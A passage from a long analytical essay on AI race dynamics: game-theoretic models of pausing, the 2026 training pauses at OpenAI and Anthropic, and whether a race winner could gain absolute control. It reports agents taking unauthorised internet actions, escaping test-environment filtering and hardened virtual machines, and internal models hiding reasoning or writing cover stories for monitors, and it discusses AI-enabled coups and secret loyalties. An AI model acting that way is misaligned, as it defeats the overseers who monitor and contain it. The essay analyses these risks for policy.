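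Whether it should do so depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. The paper's formulas give these results for two equally capable countries:

| Situation | A joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least | A country pauses even if its rival races if catastrophe is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 8.9 times |
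| Winner's advantage 30% smaller | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |

In the first row, if both countries race, each has a 42.5% chance of winning safely. If one pauses while its rival races, its chance falls to 18%, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the country considers catastrophe almost nine times as bad as victory is good. The threshold for a joint pause is much lower for both countries. Someone who believes that losing control could mean extinction would easily meet the threshold for a joint pause, and perhaps the one for pausing alone.

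When one country is well ahead, it can pause more easily, but its rival is harder to persuade to do the same. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries did the same thing, and catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. With low uncertainty, the leader does best to pause even if its rival races, because it will probably still win. The country behind does best to race, because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this situation "subversion".

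The paper argues that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. It cites surveys, the open letters of 2023 and 2025, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But most of this evidence is a few years old, and public concern is weak evidence of what a government would do in a race. Bessent refused to pause after all of these had appeared. Two of the contributors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium.

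### A race that can slow down and speed up again

Real developers can slow down for a month, watch their rivals and then decide again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model such a race between two companies. Each can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced company goes beyond what people know how to make safe, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

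Both companies can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Let α be how fast a company's profits grow as its own AI improves, and β how fast they shrink as its rival's AI improves. If the risk is constant once AI has outrun safety, there are three possibilities:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't keep pacing, and they race.
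- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is.

The first threshold compares the risk with what both companies gain by moving ahead together, and the second compares it with what one company gains by moving ahead alone. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raised g to 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger at a given moment and also makes companies more willing to wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment with people that used a game with a similar pattern. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51%, and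 safe play is the only one above 92%.

In the middle range, both companies would rather pace than race, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe. If the rival races regardless, the leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

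Two companies can keep each other pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. Abraham and colleagues find that countries can use a similar threat over many rounds of development, because a country that accelerates would lose the benefits of cooperating in later rounds. But the threat works less well when AGI is likely to arrive soon, because fewer rounds remain. If so, waiting until AGI is close before negotiating would be a mistake.

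Fudenberg and Koh's model gives another reason to start pacing AI development early. If AI is already far ahead of safety, pausing until safety catches up means losing growth for a long time while existing AI remains dangerous. If the gap is large enough, even companies that would have paced development from the start prefer to keep racing.

### Why the models disagree about slowing down

The models differ most on whether a competitor can reduce the danger by slowing down on its own. In Tan's model and in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's, it can't, because a disaster is just as likely when only the rival hurries as when both do. In *Racing to the Precipice* and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* it can, because only the winner's safety matters and the careful competitor might win. It also can in Gan's model, because each company adds its own share of the danger and slowing down removes part of it.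 Gan's assumption seems closest to the break-ins of 2026, since none of the companies involved had won the race.

The models also differ in how much a competitor can learn before it has to choose. When everyone chooses only once, nobody can reward restraint or punish a broken promise. Competitors can do both when competition is continuous, so Fudenberg and Koh's model better describes companies that release new AI every few months. But if one company gains a decisive strategic advantage, the others may have no later chance to punish it, and the last part of the race could resemble the one-shot models.

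Trust matters in every model where restraint is possible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a company can commit to going slowly, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) can always change their minds and need a reason not to. In that model, where a company that stops can never restart, too little trust leads to a race that ends in disaster, even if each company would stop if the other did.

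Each model's answer depends on quantities that the model doesn't measure. The 15% risk of catastrophe comes from surveys of researchers, and the 75% comes from a scenario. Nobody has measured how much worse Washington considers a safe Chinese victory than an American one, or how much that difference would change if laws or treaties limited what the winner could do.

The models also treat institutions as fixed while the race goes on. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, so a pause gives researchers more time but no extra staff or computing power. In the model with lead and enmity, enmity between the competitors never changes. A year of reform might cut it by half or by a hundredth. If the leader loses a quarter of its lead in that year, the formula implies that pausing for reform is right in one case and wrong in the other.

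## What happens when one competitor slows down

People who think a one-sided slowdown makes the race worse usually give one of four reasons. Followers may catch up, so that more developers share the lead. The slowdown may hold back only the careful developers. Unused computing power may build up and then allow a sudden jump. Or the work may move to secret or state projects. Each reason depends on different facts, and the interruptions of 2026 provide some evidence about them.

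### How the dispute began

In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, many people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity still dismissed the idea of slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) found this odd because the same people had spent years trying to make a superintelligence safe, which was far more ambitious. One of their reasons, which Grace took from Scott Alexander, was that pressure to slow down would mostly affect the United States and its most careful companies.

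Grace replied that countries often hold back valuable technologies, sometimes without any treaty. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence that countries would show it in a race, since no government feared that a rival's cloning programme would defeat it within a few years. The vaccine ban is also awkward for Grace's argument, because it is the kind of deadly delay that worries Bostrom.

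She also questioned whether a rival's racing is a good reason to race. In one of her games, two countries each choose whether to build powerful AI, and a country that builds it loses 1 point. If either builds it, there is a 50% chance of destruction, in which case each country loses 10 points. If they survive and only one of them built the AI, the builder takes 10 points from the other. The table gives one country's average result.

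| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Country builds | −1 | −6 |

With the same payoffs, a country does best by copying its rival if the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, it should build regardless of what its rival does, and above 90% it should never build. The upper limit is so high because defeat is just as bad as destruction in this game. If defeat meant a loss of only 5, a country would do better to hold back at any risk above 80%, even if its rival were building.

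Grace's spreadsheet model bears more directly on a one-sided slowdown. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half the benefit of its safety work also goes to the other side. In one of her cases, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. The other side still does best to put everything into safety, because its research takes the rival halfway to full safety, even though it gives up any chance of winning. Grace admits that the model probably isn't very good. The result also depends on the rival using the research, since otherwise the slower side would lose the race without making the rival's AGI any safer.

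Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made two objections to slowing down that people still repeat. A slowdown would leave an overhang of chips and better algorithms, which would make it easier for a later misaligned AI to take over. It would also tend to penalise the developers that cared about safety. If public pressure led to limits on computing power for companies that said they were building AGI, the limits might restrict the companies with safety teams but not a sceptical company that built much the same thing and called it a tool.

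Other critics objected to the timing. They thought slowing down would do more good shortly before AI became dangerous, and would be easier to achieve after something alarming had happened. What happened later supports that argument, since the leading companies endorsed a slower pace only after the break-ins of summer 2026. But Grace was right that people in the industry could be persuaded, when many of her opponents had thought it hopeless to try.

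### Whether followers catch up

Followers catch up if the slowdown lasts for a good part of the lead and they can advance without the leader's help.

Outsiders can't measure leads precisely, because a company's most capable model is often unreleased. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Accounts of the American lead over China vary more. Trump said in September that the United States was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Euronews, however, reported that China had spent the year closing the gap.

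A country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind, but Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down. A country can spend six months on safety and still be well ahead if its lead is two years, but not if it is two months. It is hard to believe both that the American lead is large and that any pause would let China win, unless China could close most of the gap very quickly by copying.

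Competitors catch up partly by copying. OpenAI says in its cybersecurity plan that advanced abilities tend to spread quickly as competitors adapt, and it doubts that a few American companies will keep the most advanced hacking abilities to themselves for long. Within a single company, a second model can come close to matching the first in weeks. On August 18, OpenAI still described Astra as an upcoming model. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reported that by September 29 the company had released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched Astra. A rival would need longer, because it would have to work out or steal what OpenAI's staff already knew.

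How much a follower relies on copying the leader affects how fast it progresses after catching up. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and stops for a year. Its follower makes one month of progress per month while it has something to copy, and half that when it doesn't. It catches up after six months, then makes three months of progress in the other six. The leader is now three months behind, but the most advanced AI has moved forward by only three months, instead of the twelve it would have if the leader had kept going. If the follower hadn't needed to copy, the most advanced AI would have moved forward by six.

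A one-sided slowdown can be a bad strategy for the company that tries it and still give everyone more time. Whether that makes the world safer depends on what happens when the two companies are level. In the model with lead and enmity, a smaller lead means less safety, and the extra nine months might not be worth it if both companies then drop their precautions. It would help if the original leader had spent its year on safety research that the new leader could use, as in Grace's spreadsheet.

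### Whether a slowdown holds back the careful

A voluntary slowdown holds back the developers who volunteer, and careful developers are more likely to volunteer. This makes the race worse only if the same developers remain the careful ones from month to month and can reduce the danger more by leading than by slowing down.

In August 2026, it became hard to tell which company was more careful. Anthropic had the more cautious reputation, but OpenAI paused first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had also paused some of its training. If a company's caution depends on what it has just discovered about its models, a slowdown doesn't permanently weaken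 the more careful company.

Slowing down may also help a company keep its staff. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. That is only his opinion, but researchers are scarce, and losing a good safety team could delay a company by more than two weeks.

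The objection is stronger when the law requires the slowdown, because a careful company can end its own pause if a reckless rival gets too close, but not one that a government has imposed on it alone. Roughly that happened to Anthropic in June. Shah's worry about badly aimed rules therefore still applies, although a company can no longer escape notice as easily by saying that it only makes tools. The main gap today is between developers within reach of American law and those outside it.

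### Overhang and displacement

Overhang is mainly a problem for long pauses that cover everyone. In a one-sided slowdown, rivals keep using new chips as they arrive, so only the developer that stopped builds up spare capacity. That capacity also helps it recover, and the faster it can advance when it resumes, the less of its lead it has lost. Warning about both a large overhang and a permanently lost lead is therefore partly double-counting.

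The length of the pause matters a great deal. If the computing power available to a company doubles every year, the company can train with about 3% more after a two-week pause than when it stopped, about 8% more after six weeks, and 100% more after a year. It would have reached the same scale without pausing, but the harm is that it gets there in one jump, without the intermediate models that researchers could have studied and that might have alarmed people in time. This would happen only if chip makers kept building at the old rate while their customers weren't training, and if the company could use all the new chips at once.

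For a slowdown at one developer to displace work, another developer must have room for the chips, money and people, and must be less careful or harder to watch. In the measured example, the work shifted within OpenAI, where researchers made up for most of Astra's lost computing power by working on other models. That weakened the slowdown, but it also moved work away from the model that worried the company most, which Grace counts as one way of slowing down dangerous AI.

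In the 1940s, Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to keep nuclear research out of the journals so that it would not help Germany. Szilard himself then worked on the Manhattan Project. The physicists may well have slowed Germany down, but they did not delay the development of the bomb. A ban of several years might give researchers a reason to move to another country or a military laboratory, particularly if it exempted military work, while a two-week pause gives hardly anyone a reason to do so.

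### A laboratory race

Real races happen once, so it is hard to know what a competitor would have done if its rival had behaved differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* studies this with an online game played for money. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338.

Each player ran an imaginary company and faced one competitor. In every round, each chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe one, which took them forward 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points each round, so nearly all the reward came from finishing first.

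A player who won using only unsafe moves had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had made unsafe moves half the time faced half that risk.

Players chose the unsafe move 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the lowest-risk group and 56% in each of the others. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, although the researchers had predicted it would. A player's general willingness to gamble didn't predict unsafe choices either.

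The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker than a reader might expect. The paper doesn't give separate percentages for players who were behind and players who were ahead, only a statistical estimate of how the gap affected their next move. By that estimate, after a round in which both players were safe, a player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time would choose it about 43% of the time if one step further ahead and about 57% if one step further behind. This effect is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves (p = 0.113). After a round in which only one player was unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and that player is slightly more likely to be unsafe again when further ahead.

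The rival's last move was a much better predictor of what a player would do. If the rival had just played unsafe, a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of doing so had roughly a 65–70% chance. If players also copy safe moves, a competitor that slows down may persuade its rival to do the same. In this game, the tendency to copy a rival looks like a more reliable influence than the fear of falling behind.

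Both findings came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, and they warn that the figures are associations, not proof that one move caused the next. The game also differs from the AI race in ways that matter here:

- Only the winner could suffer the setback. A careful player who lost was perfectly safe, whereas a careful AI company can be a victim of its rival's disaster.
- Nobody could stop. The safe player still advanced at two-thirds of the unsafe player's speed, so the game tested caution more than it tested a pause.
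- Every player had a rival, so the game can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition.

An experiment like this can show that people react to each other's caution even when they are strangers playing for £2, but it can't show how a board with billions of dollars at stake or a government that fears for its country's survival would react.

### The interruptions of 2026

On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company cut off all users to make sure it complied, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government relaxed the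 controls at the end of June, and access returned from July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Those 19 days are a poor test of a research slowdown. The order concerned access to finished models and did not require Anthropic to stop training, though it may have disrupted the company's research because some of its staff fell under the order. There is little public evidence of how rivals used the opportunity. The damage to Anthropic's business didn't last, and by late November its annualized revenue was higher than OpenAI's.

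OpenAI's pauses are more informative because they stopped training. The first was the two-week halt to reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". When the company announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

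The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If OpenAI monitored everything, a fixed number of chips would do about a sixth less work, a loss of two months' work per year. The company monitors only part of its work, so the loss is smaller, but it continues after the pause has ended. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

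Anthropic then stopped some reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). This resembles the way restraint spread in the laboratory game, but Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with, so the two companies may simply have reacted to the same kind of problem. At the least, OpenAI's pause did not lead its closest rival to abandon caution.

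OpenAI didn't immediately lose its position after pausing in the summer, either. It had released Astra by September 19, when *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was thinking of launching a model to counter OpenAI's momentum. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the work on Astra came before the pause. The delay would show mainly in later models.

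OpenAI announced its second pause on September 25. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in its test environment's filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its latest models and said it would not restart the training run involved. Customers could still use ChatGPT.

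The monitoring that came out of the first pause was probably worth having, since the alarm in this incident came well within the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August. But the company had also strengthened the barriers between its models and the internet, and an agent still got through. During and after the second pause, OpenAI built an offline environment for training. It then tested this environment by having its strongest models attack it, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

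Anthropic released a cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, during OpenAI's training pause, which ended on October 1. Anthropic had already been considering a launch before the pause began, and companies prepare releases well in advance, so the timing is weak evidence that it was taking advantage of its rival. OpenAI also released a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on September 29, while its training was stopped, which shows that a developer can stop training for a while and still have a new model to sell.

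These interruptions lasted days or weeks, while the leads between the American companies last months. The events of 2026 are therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that any pause is ruinous, but almost no evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, which is closer to what new institutions would need.

### Safety commitments under pressure

If competition makes companies less careful, there should be cases of developers weakening their rules because of a rival. One example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which since April 2025 has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed. The clause is understandable, because one company's precautions achieve less if a system with the same risks is already available elsewhere. But if every developer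 had such a clause, they could all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

The framework also slows OpenAI down by requiring safeguards during development for any model that may have reached the "critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in hacking, so it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic was not slowing down at the time, so OpenAI followed its rule despite competitive pressure not to.

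OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day. OpenAI released the less capable GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, so it still had a new model to compete with Anthropic's.

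Anthropic's behaviour in September is harder to judge. A week after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, his company was considering a launch in response to a rival. Releasing a model for competitive reasons may leave less time for testing, but it doesn't necessarily mean cutting tests. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that month with safeguards like those of the more powerful Fable models, such as passing cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Competition seems to have affected the timing of Anthropic's releases more clearly than their safeguards.

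These companies were under unusual scrutiny in 2026, and a pause after a public break-in also protects a company's reputation. Companies find it harder to keep a promise when nobody is watching and a rival is pulling ahead. Freedman expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better test because no particular incident prompted it. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is moving staff to safety and security from the teams that advance its most capable models. The delay may therefore set it back more than six weeks. Its rivals have until January to respond. If one of them pulls clearly ahead before the safety work is finished, Anthropic will have to choose between competing for the lead and keeping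 to its standards.

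## Whether the winner could take absolute control

A company that falls a few months behind loses money, but the delay matters far more if the company in front can use those months to become impossible to catch. Defenders of gradual reform expect the race to produce such a winner, and American officials fear that it would be China.

A winner needs a decisive strategic advantage to rule everyone else. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defined this as having advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Getting from the first AGI to permanent control takes five steps.

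| Step | What it needs | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI leads quickly to superintelligence | AI research that keeps speeding itself up without much outside help | Too few chips, or ideas that run out |
| The leader becomes far stronger than everyone else | A lead that rivals can't copy or steal, and a way to turn it into wealth or weapons | Close followers, theft, slow factories |
| The AI obeys a few people | Alignment that works, and nobody else able to change the AI's instructions | Misaligned AI, or shared control |
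| The leader removes its rivals | A way round nuclear weapons | Retaliation, or sabotage before the leader is ready |
| The new order becomes permanent (lock-in) | AI that goes on enforcing it after its founders die | Outside rivals, or splits among the rulers |

All five steps have to happen. If each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33%, and at 60% each it would be about 8%. Nobody knows the real probabilities. They also depend on each other, because a very fast rise to superintelligence would make most of the later steps easier, though it would probably make the AI harder to control.

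### How the first project could become a world government

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project might end up governing the world without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide what the AGI should obey. The obvious choice is to write a constitution for it and let the project's board decide wherever the constitution is unclear or needs changing. The board then controls the AGI and any more capable systems the project later builds.

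If superintelligence follows quickly, the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought admits that these examples are speculative. The project could still hand power back, for instance by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. An ordinary chain of command and a large enough lead would be enough to put the project in this position, even if nobody in it wanted to rule.

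Forethought thinks the winning project's chance of taking absolute control depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast progress lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders. A chip maker or a power company can stop a project that still needs its supplies, but has much less influence if the project can make all its progress on chips it already has.

Whether the winner could take absolute control also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. Events in June 2026 support this, when one order from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models from every user. A national project has no government above it, although other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply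 chip-making equipment unless they got access to the AI. A consortium of governments would be even harder to resist, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong opponents outside.

The argument assumes that developers can align AGI. Even if they can, the project wins only if it isn't "quickly checked by other actors". Those actors would have to notice what was happening while they were still strong enough to act, and they might have years or weeks to do so.

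### How likely a fast rise is

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, put it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough for the world to need a plan.

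Patel has moved towards the faster view. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps months. He thinks automated research would then make so much progress in one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

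Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts that current models are less productive in real jobs because they are weak at learning. Patel's forecast relies on AI's rapid progress in fields where people can easily check the results, such as mathematics. Results are easy to check in much of AI research, but not in running a police force or a steelworks. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce an AI that is very good at improving itself long before it can run a country.

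These forecasts are also about how capable AI will become, not how far ahead one developer will be. If three companies reach superintelligence within a few weeks of each other, all the forecasts could be right without any of the companies gaining absolute control.

### Whether the lead would be large enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a developer's advantage may depend on how far its AI is ahead of its competitors' AI. A developer with AI at level 30 might dominate competitors at level 15, but might not dominate those only slightly behind. People who want to race often imagine instead a threshold at which AI beats everything below it.

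On that view, a short lead is enough only if progress becomes extremely fast. Suppose developers normally gain one level a month, and the leader is three months ahead when its AI takes over the research. To be 15 levels ahead when its rival's AI does the same three months later, the leader has to gain five levels a month. With a six-week lead, it would have to gain ten a month. METR found that AI is making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, and at that speed a three-month lead would amount to only about six levels. A developer with close rivals could therefore still gain a decisive advantage, but only if progress sped up far more than it has so far.

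Followers have other ways of staying close. If extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller improvements, catching up takes fewer resources than moving ahead. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms might still let a leader pull away, as long as each improvement doesn't make the next one much harder to find.

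Distillation works only if the follower can use the leader's model. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The reasons are about safety, but keeping the models internal would also make the leaders harder to copy and leave most of the world unsure what they could do. Since both companies have such models, the gap Mills describes between them and the public isn't evidence that either is pulling away from the other.

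A rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, where a company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 people generally put the AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the companies could not reach level 4 or 5 within months. Christiano fears that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

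Model theft makes total control by one side less likely and the race more dangerous. Christiano worries that after a theft, the American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. But a thief also needs chips, and DeepSeek's founder says computing power is the main gap between China and the United States. A country with a fifth of the leader's chips could run only about a fifth as many copies of a stolen model, so its research would probably still be slower.

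### Factories, nuclear weapons and allies

Superintelligent software doesn't immediately give its owner an army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and note that robotics has advanced slowly. If a leader's automated factories started at 1% of the world's industrial capacity and doubled every six months, they would take a little over three years to match the industry that exists today. Other countries would see the factories being built and could respond.

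Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. To disarm a nuclear power by force, the leader would have to destroy or disable almost all of its warheads at once, because even a few surviving warheads could kill millions of people. Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times so that some of its warheads would survive such an attack. AI might eventually make disarming a nuclear power possible by helping to find submarines and mobile missiles, or by directing swarms of autonomous weapons against command centres before anyone could react.

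Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss these abilities as dangers of the race. The abilities are dangerous even before they work, because a country that suspects its missiles have become easy to find has reason to put them on high alert, where a false alarm could start a war. The most dangerous time may therefore come before anyone has won the race.

Rivals might also attack the leader's AI project. Some researchers propose a deterrence system called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which countries sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and finally with missiles. If every country expects this, none tries to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it for good, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until developers no longer needed a few huge data centres. Deterrence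 would also become less stable if projects could withstand hacking, because countries could then stop them only with missiles.

A leader might get its way without fighting, by outwitting other governments or making them depend on its economy. Sceptics reply that technologically superior countries have often failed to make others obey. The United States spent about $2.3 trillion on its war in Afghanistan, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite American opposition, when American power was near its peak. Lasting leadership has also depended on trade, alliances and institutions that other countries accept, and a country that frightens its allies may lose them.

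This is a good argument against expecting an American victory to settle how the whole world uses AI, but a weaker one against absolute control. The United States left Afghanistan partly because Americans no longer wanted to lose lives and spend money on the war, and a winner with an automated army would lose few lives. The winner also wouldn't need other countries to accept its institutions if it could force them to comply.

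### AI-enabled coups

The people who control the AI might not be the ones who are supposed to. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI soldiers, hackers and administrators in place of people who might refuse to help, as Soviet troops did during the 1991 coup attempt.

Such a coup could start in a government or a company. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI that answers to him personally. Someone at an AI company might train a model to have a secret loyalty, and armed forces and other companies might start using the model without detecting it. Or a few executives might keep the best systems for themselves and set thousands of copies to work on planning, hacking and persuasion. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, fewer outsiders would have comparable AI to defend themselves with.

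This requires a lead only over the group's own country, not the whole world, and that country could then be the base for something larger. For now, the plotters would face an American military with more than a million human members. The risk grows as governments hand more of their security work to AI. Governments can reduce it by having outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, requiring several people to approve sensitive uses, and insisting that military AI refuse to help anyone seize power illegally.

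Plotters also have to trust their AI, because they would be giving it weapons and authority while getting rid of the people who could keep it in check. According to Mills, researchers say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Those odds would deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control to the AI.

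Like Alexander, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a rise fast enough to bring a decisive lead also makes people more likely to lose control, and they use this to argue against the whole idea of winning. Their argument weakens the case for racing, but a fast rise would still be just as dangerous for everyone else.

### Who controls a leading company

A company that built AGI would probably make it answer either to the chief executive or to whatever body governs the company. Forethought thinks that control by the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. Control by the governing body might not be much better, because a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, conspire with it or start ignoring it. Even if he didn't, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who represent a small fraction of society.

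Anthropic is a useful test because its filing to sell shares sets out who controls it. Its shares began trading on November 19 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Public investors have almost no say. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that one special share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

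However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of the board. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October, and its share gives the trustees no financial stake. They include Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Since boards normally appoint and dismiss chief executives, the trust could in principle get Amodei removed by choosing directors willing to do it.

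This is a real check, and it protects the company from investors who want it to hurry. Anthropic could delay a model for a year without losing a shareholder vote. But if the founders and the trustees both made a terrible decision, the other owners could do nothing except sell their shares. About half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of share, but the public has much more at risk here than investors do in a photo-sharing app with an unaccountable founder.

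The trust's power also depends on whom the AI obeys. A board can dismiss a chief executive today because staff, banks and courts will act on its decision. If AI did nearly all of the company's work and took orders from the chief executive alone, the dismissal might have no effect. A company that wanted its checks to keep working after AGI would have to design the AI to obey them, and let outsiders verify that it had done so.

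### How control could become permanent

People have outlived most tyrannies. Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted freely less than two years later. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union broke up after its own leaders tried to reform it. Lock-in, an order that nobody can later undo, would require preventing all of these endings.

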